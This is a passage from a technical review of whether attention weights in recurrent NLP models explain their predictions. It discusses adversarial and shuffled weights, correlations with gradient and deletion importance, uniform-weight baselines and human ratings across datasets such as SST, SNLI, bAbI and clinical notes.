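The recipe fails when the heavily weighted words also have the most extreme contributions. Suppose the model had given "loved" a weight of 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each. The raw output would be 3.94 and the probability of positive 0.98. No other word can replace "loved", because none contributes nearly as much. To stay within 0.01 of the original prediction, "loved" must keep a weight of at least 0.75, and the largest JSD within the threshold is only about 0.08. The search can therefore support attention as an explanation when the model's output depends on keeping most of the weight where it was.

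A high score shows that very different weights can give the same prediction, since anyone can put those weights into the model and check. A low score is weaker evidence, because the optimiser may have missed weights with a higher score. In the three-word example, the weights that leave the prediction exactly unchanged all have the form $(a, a, 1-2a)$. The original has $a = 0.1$, and the JSD grows as $a$ moves away from that value in either direction. A search that starts with $a$ slightly above 0.1 climbs to (0.5, 0.5, 0), where the JSD is 0.42. A search that starts slightly below 0.1 climbs to (0, 0, 1), where the JSD is only 0.07, and gets stuck because every small step back makes the objective worse. Running several candidates and rewarding them for differing from one another makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

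Random shuffling is also a poor way to find alternative weights that preserve the output. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) compared it with setting all weights equal and with zeroing the largest weight, and found that shuffling produced fewer such alternatives. The paper's explanation is that shuffling moves the peak to a random source word and pulls the weighted sum towards that word's hidden state, a bias the other two methods don't have. Combining all three methods found many more alternatives than any one of them, but even the combined percentage is only a lower bound on how often alternatives exist.

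The model might never produce the weights that either algorithm tests. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace detach the weights from the parameters that compute them, then run a separate search for each text. With an average encoder, two occurrences of "the" always get identical weights, but shuffling can easily give one 0.6 and the other 0.001. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that adversarial weights may be unlikely under the model's own attention parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead train a whole model to produce different weights.

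### Reading the two distances

The same threshold restricts the raw output more for some texts than for others. At a probability of 0.88, a TVD of at most 0.01 means that the raw output must stay between 1.91 and 2.10. The film review about wasted time had a score of 0.01, which corresponds to a raw output of about −4.6. There the threshold allows any score from 0 to 0.02, or any raw output below −3.9. New weights could double the review's raw output to about −9.2 and the change in score would still be within the threshold.

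For the same reason, the permutation test can understate the effect of changing the weights when predictions are confident. The median change for that review was 0.006. If the score rose by that much, from 0.010 to 0.016, the raw output would have moved by about 0.5. The same movement would take the three-word review from 0.88 to about 0.92 or 0.82. Recording the change in the raw output alongside the TVD would distinguish texts where the weights hardly matter from texts where the sigmoid shrinks their effect.

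The highest possible JSD also depends on the text and may be below 0.69. The JSD reaches its maximum when all the attention moves to the word that originally had the least. For the three-word review, that gives about 0.53, so the 0.42 that the search finds is closer to the maximum than it looks. In longer texts the least-weighted word has almost no attention, so the maximum approaches 0.69 even when the original weights are equal. With equal weights, it is about 0.59 for 19 words and 0.68 for 179. If the heatmap for a long text is flat, it didn't single out any word to begin with, so a high score shows only that the model gives the same answer when its attention is concentrated on fewer words.

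To measure how much attention weights vary without an adversary, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds and computed the JSD between each model's weights and the original model's on the same texts. The weights were stable on the SST sentences. In the Diabetes dataset, another set of discharge summaries, retraining alone produced very different weights for patients without diabetes, so a high adversarial score is less striking for those patients.

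### When no reweighting matters

Suppose the three words of the invented review contribute 2.05, 1.95 and 2.00 instead of 4, 0 and 2. With the original weights, the raw output is still 2 and the probability of positive is still 0.88. The raw output is a weighted average of the contributions, so changing the weights can only move it between 1.95 and 2.05, which keeps the probability between 0.875 and 0.886. Shuffling the weights changes the probability by a median of about 0.004. The search can put all the weight on either "loved" or "it" and reach the maximum JSD of 0.53 while keeping the change in probability within the threshold.

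A standard result on random permutations shows how this case differs from a flat heatmap. Over all possible shuffles, the mean of the raw output is the plain average of the contributions, $\bar s$, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \frac{1}{T-1}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\hat\alpha_t - \frac1T\Big)^2\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(s_t - \bar s\big)^2 .$$

One factor measures how uneven the weights are, and the other measures how much the contributions differ. If either is close to zero, every shuffle gives almost the same output. Plotting the results against the largest attention weight helps identify texts with nearly even weights, but it doesn't show how much the contributions differ. In the three-word review, the weights are the same in both versions, and the standard deviation of the raw output falls from 1.14 to 0.03 only because the contributions become more similar.

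The search has a similar limit. Changing the weights can never move the raw output by more than the gap between the largest and smallest contributions, and the sigmoid is never steeper than one quarter. With two labels, then,

$$\mathrm{TVD} \le \tfrac14\,(s_{\max} - s_{\min}).$$

If the contributions in a text all lie within 0.04 of each other, every possible set of weights satisfies the 0.01 threshold.

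Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, explain why changing a trained model's attention weights can have little effect on its predictions. The weighted sum is an average of the hidden states, so if they all point in nearly the same direction, even very different weights give similar sums and therefore similar predictions. They found that the hidden states of recurrent encoders tend to be alike, perhaps because each one summarises the whole text instead of its own word. In the invented review, the states at "it" and "truly" might both encode that the writer loved the film. Moving the attention from "truly" to "it" would then leave the prediction unchanged because the classifier would get the same information from either word's state.

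## What the tests found on classification, question answering and inference

Jain and Wallace ran both tests on twelve tasks: seven in text classification, four in question answering and one in natural language inference. They trained a separate model for each task and ran the tests on held-out texts. The scores in the table are for the models with a BiLSTM encoder.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Average length in words | Score |
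|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Is this film-review sentence positive or negative? | 19 | 0.81 |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive or negative? | 179 | 0.88 |
| ADR Tweets | Does this tweet mention a bad reaction to a drug? | 20 | 0.61 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Is this post about baseball or hockey? | 115 | 0.94 |
| AG News | Is this article world news or business news? | 36 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | Does this discharge summary have the code for diabetes? | 1,858 | 0.79 |
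| Anaemia | Is this patient's anaemia acute or chronic? | 2,188 | 0.92 |
| CNN | Which name is missing from this sentence about the story? | 761 | 0.64 |
| bAbI 1 | What is the answer, given one relevant fact? | 8 | 1.00 |
| bAbI 2 | The same, with two facts to combine | 67 | 0.48 |
| bAbI 3 | The same, with three facts to combine | 421 | 0.62 |
| SNLI | Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither? | 14 | 0.78 |

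The score for question answering and SNLI is the share of correct answers. The score for classification is F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.

The model scored poorly on bAbI tasks 2 and 3. A typical task 2 story might say that Mary picked up the football and then went to the kitchen, and ask where the football is. The model has to combine both facts, and it got more than half of these questions wrong. The results for tasks 2 and 3 therefore describe attention in models that had not properly learned to combine facts, although a heatmap can still be faithful when the answer is wrong, since it is supposed to explain the answer the model gave. Vashishth and colleagues later scored about 93 percent or more on all three bAbI tasks with similar recurrent models, so the design did not cause the poor scores.

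The average encoder did about as well as the BiLSTM on classification but much worse on question answering, a difference that matters when comparing their heatmaps.

### Agreement with gradients and deletion

The next table gives the mean Kendall's tau between attention weights and the two importance measures for question answering, inference and three of the classification tasks. A range means that Jain and Wallace reported each label separately.

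| Dataset | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, average encoder | Deletion, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI 1 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| bAbI 2 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| bAbI 3 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |

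On the four classification tasks not shown, the correlation between the BiLSTM's attention and gradients was between 0.35 and 0.45. The correlation was therefore lower for question answering than for every classification task except 20 Newsgroups. A tau of 0.20 on CNN means that attention and gradients put about 60 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent for unrelated rankings.

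Poor model performance can't fully explain the weak correlations. The bAbI 1 model answered its questions correctly, yet its attention had a correlation of only 0.23 with either importance measure. The 20 Newsgroups model had an F1 of 0.94 and the weakest correlations of all.

Having two input texts doesn't seem to be the explanation either. SNLI has a premise and a hypothesis, yet attention correlates with gradients about as strongly on SNLI as on single sentences from film reviews.

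Every correlation with gradients was higher with the average encoder. On bAbI 2 the correlation was 0.84 instead of 0.17, which means that attention and gradients ranked 92 percent of word pairs in the same order instead of 58 or 59 percent. But the average encoder was much worse at question answering, so a user who chose it because its heatmaps agree better with gradients would get more wrong answers. On classification it had no such loss of accuracy, which makes the comparison fairer, and its correlations were still much higher. A large part of the reason is probably that its hidden states don't mix words.

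The share of texts with a significant correlation is misleading here too, because significance depends heavily on text length. The correlation between attention and gradient importance was significant for 99 percent of CNN stories and only 46 to 57 percent of SNLI premises, although the SNLI correlations were about twice as strong.

The significance figures also suggest an error in the published text lengths. The average for bAbI 1 is given as eight words, but even the short story about John and Sandra has ten. An eight-word text needs a tau of about 0.64 to be significant. The mean tau on bAbI 1 was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.19, yet 46 percent of the stories had a significant correlation.

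For comparison with attention's low correlations, Jain and Wallace also measured how well gradients and deletion agree with each other. Averaged over the tasks, that correlation was more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and deletion, and about 0.25 higher than the one between attention and gradients. So for most tasks, gradients and deletion agreed fairly well with each other, and the BiLSTM's attention weights agreed less with both.

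SNLI was the only dataset on which the gradient and deletion measures of word importance agreed no better with each other than attention did with deletion. If the two measures disagree that much, a modest correlation between attention and one of them is weak evidence against attention as an explanation.

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, which may contribute to this. Deleting a premise word may change the prediction largely by redistributing attention, and their gradient measure leaves out that effect. This would also fit the correlations on SNLI, which are slightly higher with deletion than with gradients, the reverse of SST. This is only a guess, and checking it would require repeating the test with gradients that flow through the attention layer.

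### Shuffled weights

Jain and Wallace found many texts in which one word had most of the attention, yet shuffling the attention weights barely changed the output. They described this as the general pattern. Neither the correlation test nor the permutation test has a pass mark, but the classification results were mostly poor on both, except for the positive Diabetes cases.

CNN question answering was an exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that, in Jain and Wallace's own plot, the model's original output was hard to reproduce with randomly shuffled attention weights, and they link this to the large number of names the model has to choose from.

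Jain and Wallace show the effect of shuffling attention weights on SNLI only in a plot. The best available number comes from Vashishth and colleagues, who trained their own models with the same kind of attention. Shuffling cut their SNLI accuracy by 41 points, from about 76 percent to 35 percent, close to guessing among three labels. Their models also lost 45 to 55 points on CNN and 65 to 69 on the bAbI tasks. The models and the measure differ from Jain and Wallace's, but these results make it unlikely that shuffling is harmless in question answering or inference.

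The correlation test and the permutation test can give conflicting results for the same task. CNN had one of the lowest correlations but clearly passed the permutation test. Its heatmaps rank most words differently than gradients do, and shuffling the weights at random changes the answer.

### Searched weights

The adversarial search was much harder to pass. For many texts, Jain and Wallace found very different weights that preserved the prediction, with JSDs often close to the maximum of 0.69. Sharply peaked heatmaps were only slightly harder to replace. Every dataset had texts in which one word got a high weight but a quite different heatmap gave effectively the same output.

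"Attention is not Explanation" prints eight pairs of heatmaps from different datasets, each comparing the original attention weights with counterfactual ones. The model's output changed by 0.001 to 0.006 in each pair, well within the thresholds set in the paper. The smallest change was for a newsgroup post arguing that baserunning can't matter much in baseball. The post mentions "baserunning" and "runs created" twice each, so it contains several useful words for a classifier that only has to tell baseball from hockey.

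Eight chosen examples don't show how often the search succeeds. They do help with interpreting a success, particularly in question answering.

#### "Where is Sandra?"

The bAbI story is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden." The adversarial weights changed the output by only 0.003. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that in the question-answering examples, the adversarial weights select another occurrence of the correct word, which here is the other "garden". The small change in output is therefore not clear evidence that attention fails as an explanation.

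The JSD can't capture this because it compares weights position by position, regardless of which word is at each one. Moving all the attention from one "garden" to the other therefore counts as the largest possible change, just as moving it from "waste" to "was" would.

Wiegreffe and Pinter find the unchanged answer unsurprising because a recurrent encoder's hidden state usually retains noticeable information about the word at its own position. The model has to output "garden", and both hidden states probably encode that word.

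The shift counts against the original heatmap under some interpretations of the heatmap but not others. If the heatmap is taken to mean that the model answered "garden" because the word was in its input, the two heatmaps don't conflict, since both support that interpretation.

A stronger interpretation is that the model answered "garden" because it found the sentence about Sandra. People usually want to know whether this is true, since a model that used John's sentence instead would be right only by luck. The shift counts against this interpretation, because the model still answers "garden" when the weights emphasize John's sentence. But it doesn't show that the model ignores who went where. The model may have used the question to pick out Sandra's sentence when it computed the original weights, which the test replaces.

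This story can't test the heatmap, because the right answer is the same for both people. A better test would be "John travelled to the kitchen. Sandra travelled to the garden." If moving the attention to "kitchen" changed the answer to "kitchen", the heatmap would pass. If the model still answered "garden", the hidden state at "kitchen" would have to contain information from elsewhere in the story, and shading "kitchen" would be seriously misleading.

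#### The minister and the camera

The CNN example has the same problem in a longer text. In the story, an education minister in India spotted a surveillance camera pointed at a shop's changing room. The dataset replaces names with numbered markers, and the task is to identify the marker for the minister who visited the shop.

The original heatmap highlights the minister's marker in the sentence about the visit. The adversarial heatmap highlights the same marker two sentences later, where the minister makes an accusation, and the output differs by 0.005 between the two.

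The first heatmap gives a more plausible explanation, because the words around the marker match the question. But the second still highlights the correct name, so the example is weak evidence that the model would give the same answer whatever it attended to.

This example also suggests how CNN could pass the permutation test and fail the adversarial search. The story has about 260 words and punctuation marks, and the minister's marker appears only twice. A random shuffle puts the largest weight on one of those two positions less than one percent of the time, while the adversarial search can move it directly to the other mention. If this is typical, many of the adversarial heatmaps for CNN may highlight the same name in a different place. Counting them would be a useful addition to the test.

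#### The man with the bike

In the SNLI example, the premise is that a man is standing outside an ice cream shop with his bike, and the hypothesis is that a man is running on foot. Replacing the attention weights changed the output by 0.002.

The explanation for the "garden" example doesn't apply as easily to inference, because the model's answer is a relation between two sentences and no word in the premise names that relation. The search for counterfactual weights therefore can't succeed just by finding another copy of the answer.

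There is still more than one good reason to reject the hypothesis, because the man is both standing and holding a bike. A heatmap that moved from "standing" to "holding" would highlight the second reason, but one that moved to "cream" would highlight a word that gives no reason. The search treats the two moves alike, so an unchanged output alone doesn't show that the replacement is a bad explanation.

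The example is also unusually favourable to the search. Its premise has 46 words and punctuation marks, compared with a dataset average of 14, so the search has many more hidden states to combine.

### Patients with diabetes

The clearest evidence for attention as an explanation came from the Diabetes dataset, in the discharge summaries of patients with diabetes. Shuffling the attention weights for these patients changed the output a lot, and the adversarial search mostly found only weights similar to the originals. For patients without diabetes, the search easily found very different weights.

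Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are strong signs of diabetes, and that the prediction drops considerably when the model doesn't attend to them. One such word might be "insulin". No word is as strong a sign that a patient doesn't have diabetes, so the model may have nothing in particular to attend to for the other patients. This fits the earlier point that the search fails when the heavily weighted words also contribute the most extreme values.

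Wiegreffe and Pinter ran a stricter test by training whole models to attend differently while making the same predictions. The positive Diabetes cases again stood out, because moving the weights away from the originals soon changed the predictions, as one would expect if the original weights mattered.

Jain and Wallace call this an exception to the rule, and it covers only 319 of the 1,614 summaries in the test set. But these are the cases in which a doctor would be most likely to want an explanation.

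Attention did best on the counterfactual tests for patients with diabetes, but it did worse on the correlation test for them than for those without. The mean tau between attention and gradients was 0.38 for patients with diabetes and 0.47 for those without, and the correlation with deletion was also lower for the first group.

The length of the summaries helps explain this. An average summary has 1,858 words, which make about 1.7 million pairs. If five of those words were strong signs of diabetes, only about half a percent of the pairs would include any of them. Even if attention and gradients both ranked those five at the top in the same order, tau would barely change, because it depends almost entirely on how the two measures order the other 1,853 words.

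### Clinical notes

Jain and colleagues repeated the tests on hospital notes averaging about 2,600 to 3,900 words, depending on the task. Their models predicted whether patients would return to intensive care within 30 days, die within a year, or be readmitted with complications after hip or knee surgery. Another model identified which of 25 conditions each patient had.

Mean correlations between attention weights and gradient importance ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 for the BiLSTM and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the average encoder. For both encoders, most predictions stayed the same under alternative attention weights. So the average encoder could do well on the correlation test but badly on the counterfactual tests.

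This replication is valuable because attention clearly helped the models, so the poor test results can't be dismissed as coming from an attention layer that does nothing. Jain and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it. Adding an attention layer to the BiLSTM raised the AUC by 0.08 to 0.13, for example from 0.66 to 0.79 for complications after knee surgery. Without attention, the BiLSTM did considerably worse than a plain logistic regression.

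The exact weights seem to have mattered less than having the layer. Jain and colleagues replaced the trained model's weights with ones derived from the logistic regression, which were often very different. The AUC fell by at most 0.05, and for knee surgery it rose by 0.02.

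## Checking first whether the model needs its attention weights

Fixing the attention weights separates the benefit of learning them from the benefit of having an attention layer, which comparing models with and without the layer can't do. Wiegreffe and Pinter use a uniform baseline, which is identical to the original model except that every attention weight equals $1/T$, so the layer averages the $T$ hidden states. They train it from scratch, which lets the encoder and the classifier adapt to equal weights.

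They treat this as the first thing to check, because a model that gains nothing from learning its weights is a poor place to look for explanations. These are their F1 scores for six of Jain and Wallace's classification tasks, all with a BiLSTM encoder:

| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
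| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter drop AG News and 20 Newsgroups from their later experiments because, they argue, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They keep SST as a borderline case. The scores alone hardly justify treating SST and 20 Newsgroups differently, since the gains are 0.009 and 0.008. On the 334 test posts of 20 Newsgroups, 0.008 is about three posts. A better reason to keep SST is that its attention weights are stable across random seeds.

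If a model performs just as well with equal attention weights, it is unsurprising that shuffling the weights barely changes its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the counterfactual tests provide no evidence against attention as an explanation on such datasets. But someone reading an AG News heatmap still faces the problem Jain and Wallace warned about, because the weights it shows make no difference to the output. The two sides agree about the news datasets and disagree about how far the result generalises.

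The baseline doesn't predict the correlation results well either. 20 Newsgroups had the weakest correlation between attention and gradients of the twelve tasks, but AG News, which benefits even less from learned weights, had about the same correlation as IMDB.

### Retraining a model and editing a trained one

Vashishth and colleagues trained some models with equal weights from the start, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did. In models that had already learned their own weights, they either made the weights equal or shuffled them. The table shows the accuracy of their recurrent models with additive attention, and how many percentage points it fell with each change.

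| Dataset | Accuracy | Uniform, retrained | Uniform, after training | Shuffled, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI 1 | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
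| bAbI 2 | 95.8 | −47.4 | −60.4 | −68.3 |
| bAbI 3 | 92.8 | −48.4 | −62.1 | −66.7 |

Yelp is a set of reviews with ratings, and MultiNLI is a second inference dataset. Vashishth and colleagues also tried random weights, which gave nearly the same results as equal weights. They drew a number between 0 and 1 for each word and divided it by the total. In a long text, no word can then get much more than twice its equal share, so similar results were to be expected.

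The IMDB row shows a weakness in using the retrained baseline to disqualify a dataset. A model trained without learned weights scores only 0.8 points lower than one trained with them, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.7. But replacing the learned weights with equal ones in the trained model lowers its score by 6.3 points, so that model does rely on its weights. A heatmap is supposed to explain the predictions of one particular trained model, so the drop after replacing its weights is the more relevant number. For AG News both drops are under one point, so the decision to exclude it is still justified.

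The hierarchical model of Yang and colleagues, whose Yelp heatmaps helped popularise this way of reading attention, shows the same pattern more strongly. Training it with equal attention weights lowers its Yelp score by 0.7 points, while shuffling the trained model's attention weights lowers it by 10.7.

### Attention as a gate

All the losses on single texts are small next to those on pairs of texts. Vashishth and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that attention over a single text is really a gate. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2017) describes the kind of gate they mean. A layer computes two sets of numbers from the same input, squeezes the second set into the range from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two entry by entry, so that the second set controls how much of the first gets through:

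$$f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$$

Here $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Attention over a single text has the same form, with the hidden states as $f(X)$, the attention scores as $g(X)$, and a softmax in place of the sigmoid. When there is a second text, the scores also depend on that text, so attention no longer reduces to this form. Vashishth and colleagues infer that weights over a single text "cannot be interpreted as attention" and so do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

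Treating attention weights as gates is a loose reduction, because sigmoid gates open and close independently, whereas softmax weights compete for a fixed total and an attention layer then adds up the results. But even if the weights are gates, a gate determines how much of a hidden state reaches the classifier, which is what someone reading a heatmap wants to know. The algebra therefore doesn't make a gate less faithful than an attention weight.

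The contrast with pairs of texts also disappears when one looks at a single prediction. In the notation used earlier, the two scores are

$$v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q),$$

where $b$ is a trained constant. For any one hypothesis, $W_2 Q$ is a fixed vector and plays the same role as $b$. It changes from one hypothesis to the next, but a heatmap shows one premise with one hypothesis. If the left-hand formula gives a gate, so does the right-hand one.

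Attention weights that act as a gate can still have a large effect, since shutting a gate can change an output completely. When Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights on the discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, which are single texts, the predictions changed a lot. In their survey *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) nonetheless repeat the gating argument as a reason why the answer to the title's question depends on the task, without examining why acting as a gate would stop the weights from being an explanation.

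### How the second text reaches the classifier

The large losses on pairs of texts have a simpler explanation. In the inference model that Vashishth and colleagues describe, one recurrent network encodes the premise and another encodes the hypothesis, but the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the premise's hidden states. The hypothesis affects that sum only through the attention weights. When the weights are equal, the sum is the average of the premise's hidden states, so the model has to predict whether the hypothesis follows from the premise without any information about the hypothesis.

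The accuracy figures fit this. On SNLI, accuracy falls by 41.8 points, from 75.7 to 33.9 percent. In Jain and Wallace's SNLI test set, 3,368 of the 9,824 pairs have the most common label, so always giving that label would be right 34.3 percent of the time. On MultiNLI, which also has three labels, accuracy falls to 34.5 percent.

Shuffling the attention weights has nearly the same effect. The hypothesis determines which premise words get the weight, and shuffling removes that information. It preserves only how peaked the weights were, which is evidently of little use.

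In question answering, the retrained models do better than this because they can still make an educated guess from the story without its question. If a bAbI story puts two people in two places, naming one of the places is right half the time, and the retrained bAbI 1 model gets 51.7 percent. On CNN the retrained model gets 32.6 percent, perhaps by choosing a prominent name. Setting equal weights in the already trained CNN model reduces its accuracy to 7.5 percent, because that model never learned to guess from the story alone.

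The large losses show that attention carries information about the second text, the hypothesis, to the classifier, but not that each weight measures the importance of its word. Any scheme that let the classifier recover the hypothesis from the pattern of weights would produce the same losses.

An older model shows what happens when the hypothesis has another way through. Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, had one network read the premise and a second network, starting from the first one's final memory, read the hypothesis. Their classifier combines the attention-weighted sum $r$ with the last output of the second network, $h_N$:

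$$h^* = \tanh(W^p r + W^x h_N)$$

The model from Rocktäschel and colleagues scored 80.9 percent on SNLI without attention and 82.3 percent with it, a gain of 1.4 points. The gain was about 42 points in the model that could use the hypothesis only through attention. The comparison isn't perfect, because Rocktäschel and colleagues removed attention altogether instead of making it uniform, but the difference is large. They also warned readers to interpret the attention weights with care, because the model could bypass them through $h_N$.

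Vashishth and colleagues also tested an adaptation of this model. With equal weights, its score fell from 78.1 to 33.9 percent. If their version had kept the direct path through $h_N$, retraining should have brought the score to near 80 percent, so they almost certainly left the path out, though their description of the adaptation doesn't mention it.

In translation, by contrast, the source sentence reaches the decoder, the part that produces the translation, through the hidden states, and averaging them doesn't erase it. Vashishth and colleagues retrained a translation model with equal weights on Multi30k, a set of image captions. BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, fell from 31.3 to 20.9. This drop is better evidence that the choice of weights matters, because the model still had the source sentence but translated it worse.

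#### Jain and Wallace's models

These losses are relevant to Jain and Wallace's own inference and question-answering models only if those models have the same bottleneck, which they do according to their paper. In its formula for the prediction, the weighted sum is the classifier's only input, and the paper gives no separate formula for tasks with two texts. Mohankumar and colleagues describe the same design for their own inference and question-answering models.

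However, a formula in a paper can simplify the code behind it, and neither paper reports an SNLI score with uniform weights. Anyone rerunning the tests can quickly check whether the hypothesis affects the output only through the attention weights by setting all the weights to $1/T$ and running the model on the same premise with two different hypotheses. Identical outputs would mean that it does. If the outputs differ, the hypothesis reaches the classifier by another route, and a small change after shuffling the weights may mean only that the model used that route.

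### Weights that work as a code

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, show that a model can learn to send information through the pattern of its attention weights. In their hypothetical example, a classifier puts all its attention on the first word of every positive text and on the last word of every negative one, whatever those words are. It could then predict the label from the position of the weight. Its heatmaps would be worthless as explanations even if its accuracy were excellent.

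To see whether anything like this happens in practice, they added four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDB review. The query encoded the whole review, but the model could attend only to the first five words and the four added tokens. Words after the fifth could therefore influence the prediction only through the attention weights, much as the hypothesis does in the SNLI models. They kept the word embeddings fixed so that the model couldn't give the four tokens meaning by changing their vectors.

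Since the four tokens appear in every review, a heatmap that marked important words would leave them almost blank. But when the rest of the model just summed the weighted vectors, 68.0 percent of the attention in positive reviews went to "A". In negative reviews, 0.1 percent went to "A" and 93.4 percent to the other three. Replacing the sum with a more complex network made the pattern less extreme, with the four tokens getting 17.0 percent of the attention in positive reviews and 85.2 percent in negative ones. Bai and colleagues suggest that "A" came to stand for positive because its embedding happens to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the other three are slightly closer to "bad".

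The set-up is artificial, and the percentages come from the training reviews, so they show what attention can do, not how often it does so. But this model would look very dependent on its attention, because equal weights would erase the code and accuracy would presumably drop sharply. A heatmap with "A" shaded would correctly show what the classifier received, but not which words of the review caused the model to choose "A".

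One remedy Bai and colleagues propose is to train the classifier with random attention weights, freeze it, and then train the attention layer, so that the two can't learn a shared code. This could hardly work in an SNLI model where the hypothesis reaches the classifier only through the attention weights. Random weights carry no information about the hypothesis, so the classifier would learn to guess.

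### Removing a single weight

Vashishth and colleagues also claim that attention correlates with measures of feature importance on pairs of texts. Their evidence doesn't come from gradients, and they compute no rank correlation. They set the largest attention weight to zero and measure how far the prediction moves, using the JSD. Then they do the same with a randomly chosen weight and take the difference:

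$$\Delta \mathrm{JS} = \mathrm{JS}(p, q_{\{i^*\}}) - \mathrm{JS}(p, q_{\{r\}})$$

Here $p$ is the original prediction, and the two $q$'s are the predictions without the top weight $i^*$ and without a random weight $r$. The difference is plotted against the gap between the two weights. It stays small for single texts even when the gap is wide, but is substantial for pairs of texts and translation.

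Deleting the largest weight tests only one word per text, while Kendall's tau compares the ranking of all the words. It also has the same problem as shuffling. If the pattern of weights carries information about the hypothesis, deleting the largest weight damages that information, and the prediction should change whether or not the word itself is important.

Gradient measurements, if anything, suggest the opposite. In Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM models, attention agreed less with gradients on question answering than on most classification tasks. With an ordinary recurrent encoder, Mohankumar and colleagues found average Pearson correlations between 0.43 and 0.80 on eight classification datasets, and between 0.16 and 0.58 on six datasets where each input has two texts.

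### What human raters made of the heatmaps

Vashishth and colleagues showed annotators heatmaps from IMDB and bAbI. For each dataset, they mixed 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights, and asked whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to the model's prediction. The annotators agreed closely with one another, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.84 on IMDB and 0.82 on bAbI.

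| Examples | Top words judged relevant | Prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original weights | 84% | 91% |
| IMDB, shuffled weights | 12% | 84% |
| bAbI, original weights | 98.5% | 98% |
| bAbI, shuffled weights | 22% | 24% |

Vashishth and colleagues take this to show that attention reflects the model's reasoning on bAbI but not on IMDB. But the annotators couldn't see how the model reached its answers, so the middle column measures plausibility, and by that measure the original heatmaps did well on both tasks. The contrast between the tasks appears only in the last column, where it matches the result of the shuffling experiment.

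They also point to a review that reads "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video." The model's top words were "great", "too" and "bad". They take this as evidence of gating, since the words support opposite verdicts. But attention weights are never negative, so they can't show which verdict a word supports, and a faithful measure of the size of each word's effect might well pick out the same three words.

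How plausible annotators find a heatmap also depends on what they compare it with. Mohankumar and colleagues asked annotators to choose between heatmaps from an ordinary recurrent model and heatmaps from one trained to keep its hidden states distinct. On bAbI 1, the annotators preferred the second model's heatmap 99 percent of the time, although Vashishth's annotators had approved of almost all the bAbI heatmaps from ordinary models.

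The full breakdown of the ratings provides a better argument for attention on bAbI than the one Vashishth and colleagues make, because it links correct answers to weight on particular words, which the overall drop in accuracy can't do. Shuffling sometimes puts the weight on relevant words by chance. When it did, the bAbI model was right 43 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent when the top words were irrelevant. On IMDB, the model was right about equally often either way, at 79 and 85 percent. The bAbI estimate is rough because only about 22 of the shuffled examples had relevant top words.

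## What a low correlation does and does not show

In Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM models, the average Kendall's tau between attention and gradient importance never reached 0.5. This low correlation is evidence against attention as an explanation only if tau measures the kind of agreement that matters to someone reading a heatmap, and only if gradients and deletion measure a word's importance well. Other researchers have questioned both assumptions.

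### Swaps among unimportant words

Because tau gives every pair of words equal weight, two importance measures can agree about the one word that matters and still get a negative score. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate this with invented scores for a seven-word review:

| Word | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| old | 0.02 | 0.05 |
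| Japanese | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| movie | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Rashomon | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| great | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Both methods give "great" more than ten times the score of any other word, so the two heatmaps would look almost the same. But the methods rank the other six words in opposite orders. Of the 21 pairs of words, the methods agree on the order of the six that include "great" and disagree on the other 15, so tau is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43.

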